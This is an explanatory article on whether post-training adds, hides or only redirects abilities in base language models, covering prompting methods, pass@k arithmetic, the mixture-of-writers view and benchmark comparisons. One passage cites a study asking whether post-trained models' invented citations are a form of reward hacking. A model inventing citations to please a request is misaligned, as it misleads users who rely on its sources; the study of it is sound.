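# Base Models, Chat Models and Prompting: Does Fine-Tuning Add Ability, Hide It or Only Change How It Is Reached?

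## Base models, chat models and the claim in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates what text is likely to come next. Developers make one in two phases. During pretraining the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web. What comes out is a base model, and it does one thing: it continues text. During post-training the developers train the same network further, so that it follows instructions and holds conversations. That produces a chat model, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar products. (Models with "instruct" in their names are chat models in this sense too.)

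Almost everyone who uses a language model uses a chat model, and some skilled users think this is a loss. They say a base model does better work than its chat version when given a well-written opening to continue, so post-training must be hiding or destroying ability. If they are right, ordinary tests of chat models understate what the underlying networks can do. But the argument contains several claims that need different evidence, and people often treat evidence about one claim as if it settled another.

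### How a base model produces text

Language models work in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

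If the software always picks the most probable next token, the same prompt gives the same output every time, and the output tends to be repetitive. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the output can differ from run to run. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens even more, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. A model therefore has many possible answers to a question, and may get it right on one run and wrong on the next.

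Pretraining relies on the same act of prediction. The training program hides the upcoming text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the network's parameters to make that token more probable. The documents supply the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Nothing in the procedure rewards helping a reader. On the web, some questions are followed by an answer and others by another question, as in an exam paper, and the model learns to predict both.

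### What post-training does

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, written by people or by other models, and train the model on them with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. Next, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

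The early template for this process was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. The fine-tuning used little data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports about 13,000 prompts for the example responses, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check without human judgement of quality. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes training software that compares mathematical answers with known solutions. The software also runs code against test cases and gives a reward only if every test passes. Formal checkers decide whether a response obeyed the constraints in an instruction. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the model scored 80.2 after supervised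 fine-tuning, 85.8 after reinforcement learning and 89.6 after a further round of preference training.

Post-training recipes vary between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base and post-trained models, describes several. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. For Apertus 1.5 8B, reinforcement learning came before preference training, and a final alignment stage followed. One branch of OLMo 3 7B had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. Because of these differences, a result about a 2022 model tuned to please raters may not hold for one post-trained on mathematics problems with known answers.

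A chat model still only continues text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, treats this as the key to understanding chat models in its documentation page *Chat templates*. The conversation works because of the chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The developers put these markers into the training conversations, and the software adds them around whatever a user types, usually without displaying them. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

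### One question, put three ways

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, shows how GPT-3, the base model, and InstructGPT responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests for explanations to a six-year-old: gravity, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's response began "People went to the moon". GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction, because the original request could easily come from a list of similar ones. Barolo ran one prompt through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3-3B, a small recent model, and the base version also treated the instruction as text to complete.

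The same request can also be placed in a document where an answer comes next. For example, a page could open with the title of a children's science magazine, followed by a letter from Ella, aged six, asking how people got to the moon, and then the words "Our astronomer replies: Dear Ella,". The natural continuation is an explanation for a small child. Writing this kind of opening is called continuation priming. When it works, it works because the base model has learned which kinds of text belong in which kinds of document.

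Few-shot prompting is a simpler technique in which the user places several solved examples before the question to show the model what should follow. A "zero-shot" prompt has no examples. To get a story about a frog, for instance, the user can give the model two finished frog stories and leave room for a third, or write only the first lines of a frog story.

In the InstructGPT study, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt lowered that to 71%. Since 50% would be a tie, the prompt closed about two-fifths of the gap. The study doesn't show whether a better prompt would have closed the rest.

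### Four claims that go under one name

People who say that base models are "really" better may mean any of these:

1. A well-prompted base model does better than its chat version.
2. A well-prompted base model does as well as its chat version.
3. Post-training removes abilities that the base model had.
4. Post-training leaves abilities in place but makes them harder, or easier, to reach.

A fair test can settle whether a base model equals or beats its chat version on a given task. Such a test gives both models the same problems, grader and number of attempts, and puts as much work into the chat model's prompt as into the base model's. If the base model gets a carefully written document and the chat model gets a bare question, the difference in scores mostly reflects the prompts. In a fair test, a higher score for the base model supports the claim that it is better, while a higher score for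 the chat model counts against both that claim and the claim that the two are equal. Showing that they are equal requires a test large enough to detect any difference that would matter, since a smaller test could miss it.

The same prompt can affect a base model and a chat model differently, so using it for both does not guarantee a fair comparison. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked base and post-trained models for citations and counted how many did not exist. The request sharply raised the rate of invented citations in post-trained models but lowered it in three of the four base models. Across fifteen models, the effect of the request differed between the two kinds by 41.5 percentage points. Using a chat template for both can also be unfair, since a base model has never learned one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) instead had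 both kinds continue plain text after the same six worked examples. This removes one difference but takes the chat model out of the format in which it learned to answer. It seems safest to try each model in several formats and compare the best results.

The claim that post-training removes abilities is harder to establish, because it implies that nothing will bring them back. Evidence for it would be a task that the base model can do but the chat model cannot, whatever the prompt, even over many attempts. A single success by the chat model refutes the claim for that task, unless it was a lucky guess. Researchers can also retrain the chat model briefly to see whether the ability returns, but they need to give the same retraining to a control model that never had the ability. If the chat model learns much faster than the control, it had kept some of the ability, but if both learn at the same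 speed, the ability may be gone.

The fourth claim is that post-training changes how easily one can reach an ability, for better or worse. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. Its reason was that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the more general view that nearly all knowledge and ability come from pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches style and format. Critics of chat models agree that the abilities are already there, but argue that post-training makes them harder to reach. Either version would be supported by a gap between the base and chat models that shrinks or disappears when the prompt, the format or the number of attempts changes. Two findings would count against the claim, namely an ability that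 no effort recovers from the chat model, or a new ability in the chat model that no effort can find in the base model. The second would mean that post-training adds something, a possibility that none of the four claims allows for.

So even when a base model wins a fair comparison, post-training may only have made some abilities harder to reach, which would produce the same scores as destroying them.

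### How many attempts: pass@k

Much of the evidence comes as a number called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The score for a whole test is the average of this over its problems.

Suppose a hypothetical chat model has a 0.9 chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a test set and never solves the rest. A hypothetical base model has a 0.2 chance per attempt on each of 80% of the problems and never solves the other 20%. On a single attempt, the chat model scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the base model scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of twenty attempts succeeds, the chat model scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.1^20), or about 0.50, and the base model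 scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.8^20), or about 0.79.

| Attempts (k) | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The base model overtakes the chat model at the fifth attempt, so which model is better depends on k, the number of attempts, and the right k depends on the use. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate twenty programs and keep the one that passes. Someone who asks a medical question and can't check the answer effectively gets one attempt, and should want the chat model.

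Scores at high values of k also need careful interpretation. Random guessing on a four-option question scores 0.997 at pass@20, so the measure means little where a guess can easily be right. The invented chat model has no chance of solving half its problems, but a real test can show only that twenty attempts failed. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all twenty attempts about 82% of the time. A base model's lead at pass@20 may therefore make it look as if the chat model has lost an ability when its chances of success have only become small.

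The sampling method also matters. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base and chat models at pass@20. They sampled the base models by branching on the most likely first tokens and then always taking the most probable continuation, but used ordinary repeated random sampling for the chat models. They left testing chat models with the first method to later work, so part of any difference they found may come from the sampling method.

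### Which models outsiders can test

All these comparisons need both a base model and the chat model made from it, but for the leading closed models the public gets only the chat model. OpenAI used to be a partial exception, because developers could use GPT-3's base versions through its Completions interface, which continued raw text. When OpenAI opened GPT-4 to developers in general, it labelled that interface "legacy", replaced the old base models with two new ones, davinci-002 and babbage-002, and said it had no plans to release new models there. OpenAI's *Deprecations* then set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both. By November 2026 neither was on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown, presumably because they had been shut down.

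iter.ca's *Getting chat-tuned models to act kinda like base models*, a blog post from the time of Claude Opus 4.6 or later, complains that no frontier laboratory lets the public use its frontier base models. As a workaround, it describes tricks for getting chat models to continue documents. One is to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue from there. According to iter.ca, OpenAI never allowed this, Anthropic stopped allowing it with Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini models still allowed it when the post was written. Even when such tricks work, the text comes from a post-trained network and is no substitute for the base model's own continuations.

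Developers can compare their own base and tuned models, and they occasionally publish the results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that base GPT-4 and the tuned model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Outsiders could not try other prompts on that base model.

Independent researchers therefore work mostly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Munjal and colleagues used only such models for this reason. Even an open-weight model may be released without its base version. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Microsoft withheld the base version of Phi-4 because of safety concerns, and the newsletter Interconnects AI reported that only some sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 came with base models. Other projects publish everything. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of a checkpoint, a saved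 copy of the model, from every major stage of training, so anyone can see at which stage a score changed.

Open-weight models can be large. The sixteen in Munjal and colleagues' comparison range from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. But the makers of closed models mostly don't disclose what kind of post-training they used or how much, so any conclusion about its effect on those models is extrapolated from other models.

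## Why writing the start of a document can bring out better answers

Many documents contain mistakes, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting those too. If most forum replies to muddled questions about sleeping pills are also muddled, then a muddled reply is a good prediction. A base model that gives a bad answer may therefore be doing what its training rewarded. The argument for continuation priming is that the model might give a better answer if the document began the way a well-informed person would write it.

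### A prompt as evidence about the writer

The text of a prompt carries clues about who wrote it, such as spelling, vocabulary and layout. An ideal predictor would use the clues to work out how likely each kind of writer is, and then average what those writers would put next:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(writer | prompt) × p(answer | writer, prompt),

where the sum runs over all kinds of writer.

Suppose a document's writer is either an expert, who answers a question correctly 90% of the time, or a layman, who does so 30% of the time. A neutral prompt gives the expert a weight of 0.1, so the chance of a correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. An opening that looks like an expert's work raises that weight to 0.7, and the chance becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Accuracy doubles without any change to the network. Even if the expert's weight were 1, accuracy would reach only 0.9.

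To raise the experts' weight from 0.1 to 0.7, the opening has to be 21 times as likely to come from an expert as from a layman, because the odds must rise from 1:9 to 7:3. Solved examples can provide this evidence, since each correct answer in the prompt is three times as likely from an expert (0.9 against 0.3). If the answers are independent, one correct example raises the experts' weight from 0.1 to 0.25, and three raise it to 0.75. A single wrong example lowers it from 0.1 to below 0.02. So few-shot prompting could improve answers a lot without teaching the model anything.

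Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) give the general version of this in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. A network that learns to predict sequences from many different sources approaches an ideal predictor, which combines predictions for each source and gives more weight to the sources that better fit the text so far. They also show that a perfect prompt exists when the target is a single source that pretraining covered, because some long enough sequence of ordinary tokens will make the ideal predictor settle on that source. They warn that limited data and imperfect training may keep large language models from reaching this ideal.

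The proviso about length matters. In one of their experiments, small networks learned to predict flips of coins with randomly chosen biases. The researchers tried every possible prefix of six flips, and none made the networks' predictions optimal for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After six flips, this is 0.125 for no heads and 0.25 for one, so no prefix gives exactly 0.2. Six flips are also so little evidence that the estimate keeps changing as more flips arrive. A single sentence announcing that an expert is writing may be equally weak evidence.

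### The first tests, on GPT-3

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) was probably the first academic paper to make this argument. GPT-3 usually scored higher with more examples in its prompt, and a common interpretation was that it learned the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell thought the examples mostly helped with "task location", which means indicating which of the many tasks the model had already learned it should perform. They used translation as a test case because a few sentence pairs aren't enough to teach French.

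They tested two of GPT-3's smaller versions, Babbage and Curie, on a standard set of French sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. One of their own prompts, the "simple colon", has "French:" and the sentence on one line, then "English:" on the next. The "master translator" prompt introduces the French phrase and follows it with a statement that a masterful translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

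| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt that used only the two language names, each followed by a colon, to label the text produced better translations than OpenAI's format with ten solved examples. Adding one example to the colon prompt made the translations worse. After looking at the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the model was continuing the example as if it were part of a story, so content from the example appeared in the translation.

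These results support task location fairly well but give little support to the idea that an expert framing brings out expert work. The masterful translator prompt scored slightly lower than the bare colon prompt on Curie and three points higher on Babbage. Most of the gain seems to come from getting the model to translate at all. Given OpenAI's zero-example prompt, it often produced another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of a translation. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that, without those failures, the scores for zero and sixty-four examples would be close, but they did not run that analysis.

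The comparison has other weaknesses. With sixty-four examples, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 for the model that probably corresponds to Curie, five points above the best zero-example prompt. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test through the interface. Three of their four comparable reruns also scored lower than OpenAI's published results (on Curie, 24.1 against 31.4 with one example), which makes the new prompts look better by comparison. They could only guess at the reasons. They wrote that most of GPT-3's worst zero-example results could be improved in the same way, but they lacked the time and money to publish scores for more than one task. The study included no chat model, so it can't show that a base model beats one.

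### Ways to narrow the continuation

A prompt produces a distribution over everything that anyone might write next. Reynolds and McDonell therefore advise writing a prompt that fits the continuation the user wants and clashes with the ones the user doesn't want. "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence doesn't clash with a second French sentence, because the passage to translate might be longer than one sentence. Quotation marks around the sentence help, although a French passage can contain quotations. After the simple colon prompt, which ends with "English:", hardly anything except an English translation makes sense.

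They also recommended proxies, familiar characters or situations that stand in for a long list of requirements. If a user asks directly for thorough, simple explanations and frank corrections, the model might write a comic dialogue in which it corrects everything. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities, and the model is less likely to stray from them.

Apart from picking a writer, an opening can help by leading the model to work through a problem before it answers. If the first token after a question has to be the verdict, the network has only one pass through its layers to work it out. An opening such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" leads the model to write out intermediate results, which then become part of the text it continues. Later researchers called this written-out reasoning a chain of thought. In the formula, writing out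 the steps changes p(answer | writer, prompt), the accuracy of each writer, and could change the 0.9. The paper's demonstrations are less impressive than the idea. Given f(x) = x·x and asked for f(f(3)), GPT-3 split the problem into steps but answered 27 instead of 81.

### When a prompt fails

Reynolds and McDonell built on experiments that GPT-3 users had published online, and considered those of the essayist Gwern Branwen the most comprehensive. Gwern's principle is that sampling can prove that a model has a piece of knowledge, but not that it lacks it. A correct answer that would be very hard to guess must have come from the network, but a wrong one may come from ignorance, a poor prompt or an unlucky sample.

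*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a text prompt of limited length can make a given transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) answer a given set of questions within a permitted level of error. Anyone can quickly check whether a particular prompt works, but no known method always finds a working prompt quickly or quickly establishes that none exists. The proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles, so the search may be much easier for ordinary models and tasks.

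Taken alone, Gwern's principle would make any claim of hidden ability impossible to refute, because one can always say that nobody has found the right prompt yet. But a failed search is some evidence that the ability isn't there. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a thorough search would find it 80% of the time if it were there. If the search fails, the probability drops to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If all we tried was a single careless prompt, the probability should barely change.

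### Simulated characters and human choosers

*Janus' simulators* (Alexander, 2023) summarises how the pseudonymous writer Janus extended the idea of many possible writers. In Janus's view, a language model is a simulator, rather than an agent with goals or an oracle that tries to tell the truth. It can produce the behaviour of many different characters, depending on the text it has to continue. A character may lie, plan or make mistakes without this being a fixed property of the network. The whole course of a text therefore matters for prompting, because a character who starts to ramble makes further rambling more likely.

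Loom is a tool for working with models in this way. According to the notes page *loom*, a user writes a prompt, generates many continuations, picks one and branches again from there. One view shows the whole tree and another shows a single path as continuous text. The theory behind Loom comes from *Multiversal views on language models*, in which Reynolds and McDonell describe language models as generators of multiverses and call for interfaces that connect them to human imagination.

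People have produced striking texts by generating several continuations at each step and choosing among them, but much of the quality may come from the person's choices. Suppose a model writes a good next paragraph 20% of the time. Its chance of writing ten good ones in a row unaided is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If a person looks at twenty candidates for each paragraph and keeps a good one whenever there is one, the chance of success at each step is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 0.988, and the chance of ten good paragraphs is about 89%. In practice the model would probably do better than this, since each good paragraph is evidence that the document's author writes well.

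The person in this example has written nothing, and the model can produce good paragraphs. But it can't tell which ones are good, or at least nobody has asked it to, and that judgement is a large part of what people mean by writing well. With factual questions, the correct answers may come entirely from the person choosing. Someone who knows the answers to a true-or-false test can get a perfect score by flipping a coin for each question until it lands on the right side. A text made with Loom is good evidence that the model can produce each passage with some reasonable probability, but poor evidence of what the model does alone. For a fair comparison with a chat model, the same person would have to choose among as many of the chat model's drafts.

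### How far the expert framing can go

A prompt that works by selecting a writer can't make a model better than the best writer the model can imitate, because an average can't be larger than its largest term. In the example with experts and laymen, no choice of writer raises the accuracy of a randomly drawn answer above 0.9. The best writer the model can imitate may be worse than the best one in the training data, because the network imitates imperfectly.

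The limit applies to single random draws. If experts have a 90% chance of being right on each question, the correct answer is the most probable one, so a user who always takes the most probable answer gets every question right. This would work even with laymen if their wrong answers were scattered widely enough that the correct answer was still the most common. But if experts share a misconception about a tenth of the questions, the most probable answer to those is wrong and the limit is still 90%.

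Exaggerating the expertise may backfire, because fictional characters are more likely than real experts to introduce themselves as the greatest mind in history. Suppose such an opening gives experts a weight of 0.3, laymen 0.1 and novelists 0.6, and that answers in novels are right 20% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.42, hardly better than with the neutral prompt.

Reynolds and McDonell give what seems to be an example of this, though they present it as a useful template. Their prompt describes an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question, living or dead, real or fictional. When the question was how to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, GPT-3 filled in the name Elon Musk, and the text continued with the narrator's surprise that the expert was not a philosopher or a computer scientist. This makes sense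 as a turn in a story, but a single unscored output doesn't show how often grand framings do harm.

### What no prompt can change

The mixture formula assumes that the right writer is somewhere in the mixture. Genewein and colleagues say that prompting an ideal predictor can fail, and training may be necessary, when a task demands behaviour unlike anything in pretraining or when the target is itself a mixture. For example, no prefix could make their coin networks predict optimally for a coin whose bias might be either 0.2 or 0.8, because more flips only shift the prediction toward a single bias. Retraining all of a network's parameters did make it predict optimally.

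Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked for limits in the machinery of the transformer. Its attention layers let each token draw information from other tokens in the text, in proportions that add up to one. Say a token draws on three others in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prompt placed in front attracts half of the attention, the proportions become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. They have shrunk but still stand at 6 : 3 : 1. In general,

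new weight = old weight × (1 − share taken by the prefix).

Within that attention layer, a one-token prefix can only scale down the original output and shift it in one fixed direction, while a longer prefix can shift it in more directions. Training can also change how the layer divides its attention among the original tokens.

Petrov and colleagues tested a consequence of this with prefix-tuning, in which a program optimises strings of numbers placed before the text at every layer. Prefix-tuning is more powerful than prompting because every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, while many prefixes correspond to no text. They trained a tiny transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. For descending order, fully retraining the model gave 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning gave 0%.

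A second network had learned four tasks, with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do, and it performed each about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix made it perform the chosen task at least 90% of the time. The mixture formula applies here too, with tasks in place of writers. A larger network that had learned the same four tasks could also be steered to a combination absent from its training, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which required a new skill. So the "best writer" a prompt can reach need not match any author in the training data, as long as the model has learned the component skills.

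It is unclear how far these results carry over to large models. The failed sorting test used a prefix of length one, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a page of text. The rule about proportions holds within one layer, but Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can change attention in the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes, especially longer ones, considerably changed the attention patterns of actual language models but still performed badly. It concludes that fixed attention is not the reason for the poor performance. The finding that prompts select and combine skills seems better supported than the fixed-attention explanation for it.

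A simpler limit is the number of possible prompts. If a vocabulary has three tokens, and prompt, question and answer are one token each, there are 27 ways to assign answers to questions but only three prompts, so no prompt can produce most of the assignments. Yu and colleagues prove a related result for longer prompts, that for some sets of questions no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers. They also find that prompts much shorter than the task rarely help, while very long ones tend to outweigh the question, so that different questions get the same answer. A prompt's success on a few examples carries over to new ones only if the examples are numerous relative to the prompt's length, so someone who refines a long opening on five test questions may learn very little about how it will do on others.

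### Post-training as a change of default

Alexander describes a chat model as a simulator that training has fixed in the role of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. In the formula, post-training changes the weights on the writers before the user types anything. If it gives experts a default weight of 0.7, the chat model scores 0.72 on a bare question, while the base model scores 0.36 and needs a well-written opening to match the chat model.

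So the argument from training alone predicts that a good prompt helps a base model catch up with a chat model. To predict that the base model will do better, we have to assume that an assistant is the wrong kind of writer for the task. This may be true in chess, where a base model can continue a game record that lists the players' high ratings. But chat models respond to prompting too, so we also have to explain why a prompt couldn't make the chat model imitate the right kind of writer.

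The formula offers an explanation. Suppose a certain kind of novelist has a weight of 0.05 in the base model, and a good opening raises it to 0.8. If post-training has cut the starting weight to 0.005 and changed nothing else, the same opening raises it to only about 0.28. The model can still imitate the novelist, and a longer or more distinctive opening could make up the difference. Some opening would be enough unless the weight had fallen to zero or training had damaged the network's imitation of the novelist.

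## Exam questions and mathematics: base and chat models compared

Many direct comparisons between base and chat models use exam questions because a program can check the answers, but the results disagree. Base models have matched chat models on school and university exams and beaten them by a few points on medical questions. On mathematics, they have scored anywhere from 33 points higher to 38 points lower. Much of this spread comes from how researchers prompted the models, sampled their answers and marked them.

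### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In 2023, OpenAI compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Both received a few-shot prompt laid out as an answer key, with an explanation before each answer, and both wrote their own explanation before choosing a letter. The base model was therefore continuing a kind of document that gives correct answers.

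The base model scored higher on 15 exams and the post-trained model on 13. After post-training, the score on SAT Math fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, while the score on GRE Quantitative rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. These two exams test similar mathematics, and the scores fit differences of only three questions out of 58 on the SAT and four out of 40 on the GRE. Gaps of that size often arise by chance, so they are weak evidence that post-training damaged some skills and improved others. OpenAI left essays and other written answers out of the comparison because its way of sampling them probably favoured the model that could follow instructions.

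Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, also had access to the base model and found that it did better than the released model. They used medical exam questions, including official practice material for the US licensing exam, with either no solved examples or five. Their software pushed the models to output only an answer letter, so either version was unlikely to lose marks for a badly formatted reply. They put the base model's advantage at 3 to 5%. It led in 34 of the 36 comparisons they published, tied one and lost one. For example, on US-style questions with five options and no solved examples, the base model scored 81.4% and the released model 74.7%.

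Solved examples closed some of the gap. On the licensing material they cut the average difference from 4.1 points to 1.5, but on the other question sets it only went from 3.5 to 3.0. Having to answer at once with a letter may have hurt the released model, which OpenAI had trained to write full replies. However, when Nori and colleagues let it reason step by step on the licensing questions, it did no better. OpenAI's own comparison also included one set of questions for doctors, on which the base model scored 77.9% and the post-trained model 74.7%, even though both wrote explanations first. A small loss on medical questions therefore seems real for the 2023 model, at least with simple prompts. (The released model later did better with Medprompt, a more elaborate prompting method.)

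### Chain-of-thought decoding

The largest recent comparison relies on a special way of sampling from base models. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, developed it to find out whether base models can work through a problem when nothing in the prompt tells them to. "Decoding" means turning a model's probabilities into text. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, has five steps:

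1. Write the question after "Q:" and end the prompt with "A:".
2. Take the ten most probable first tokens of the answer, instead of only the top one.
3. Continue from each of them by always choosing the most probable next token. This gives ten texts with different openings.
4. Find the final answer in each text and calculate the model's confidence in it.
5. Return the answer with the highest confidence.

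The confidence depends on how far the model's first choice was ahead of its second choice while it was writing the answer:

confidence = average over the answer's tokens of (probability of the top token − probability of the second token).

One of their questions was whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. The most probable opening led to the answer "odd", with a confidence of 0.117. Another opening, which began with "1964", led to "even", with a confidence of 0.949. Once the model has written the year, it only has to determine whether that number is even.

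Another question was about the price of 16 glasses when every second glass is discounted. Several openings led the model straight to $60, with confidences below 0.06, and a majority vote would have picked that answer. One opening led the model to write out the calculation and reach the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, chain-of-thought decoding raised the score of Google's base model PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, compared with 67.8% for the instruction-tuned version of the same size. Ordinary random sampling helped much less, because most random samples start by stating an answer. With the base version of Mistral-7B, a majority vote over ten random samples scored 12.9% on GSM8K, and chain-of-thought decoding scored 25.1%. On artificial tasks of adjustable difficulty, the models could produce correct reasoning when a solution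 took one or two steps but began to struggle at three. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) adds that when the same answer appears several times in a text, the confidence can depend on which occurrence the software scores.

Wang and Zhou also tried the method on the chat version of Mistral-7B. "Standard" in the table means always taking the most probable token, and the scores are percentages.

| Test | Base, standard | Base, new method | Chat, standard | Chat, new method |
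|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
| Even or odd birth year | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

The chat model scores higher than the base model on all three tests when both use the same decoding method. If only the base model uses the new decoding method, it scores higher on two of the three.

### Eight pairs of open models

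Munjal and colleagues made this second kind of comparison with eight pairs of models. They sampled the chat models repeatedly, without the step that picks the most confident answer, and scored both kinds of model at pass@20.

They used four tests. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, and Math-500 has 500 harder ones. Math-Perturb Hard has 279 problems from the same source as Math-500, altered so that familiar solution patterns no longer work. MedCalc has about a thousand clinical calculations of 55 types, such as working out a dose or a risk score. The table gives pass@20 in percent, with the base model's score first in each pair.

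| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, 8 examples | MedCalc, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 85.8 | 42.7 / 30.4 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 / 72.0 | 93.3 / 90.1 | 61.9 / 39.3 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 / 61.9 | 73.9 / 81.3 | 62.1 / 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 / 67.9 | 93.0 / 96.1 | 52.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 70.1 / 60.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 |
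| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 |

Without examples, seven of the eight base models outscored their chat versions on GSM8K, and Llama3-70B's chat version was 32.7 points behind. With eight solved examples, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the chat model in the other four, and no gap exceeded about 7 points. On MedCalc, the base model scored higher in six pairs, while the chat versions of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 beat their base models by 4.8 and 2.8 points. Munjal and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning may change how to bring out a model's reasoning, and that it makes models more dependent on solved examples.

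Some of the MedCalc figures look like mistakes. The results for the SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B base models are identical in six of seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh, although different companies made them. The two largest gaps in the table come from these rows. Both models' scores also fall from about 62% to about 45% when the prompt includes a solved example, while the five larger base models improve. In another table, which covers prompts with one example, the row for the Qwen3-0.6B base model is identical to the zero-example row for Qwen3-8B. All these figures come from the paper's first version, dated 19 January 2026.

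Kimi-K2's chat version rose from 38.0% to 70.1% on MedCalc when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer. The base models' scores were identical under both headings for all eight models. These scores probably come from a single set of runs, and if so, they can't show that base models are less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

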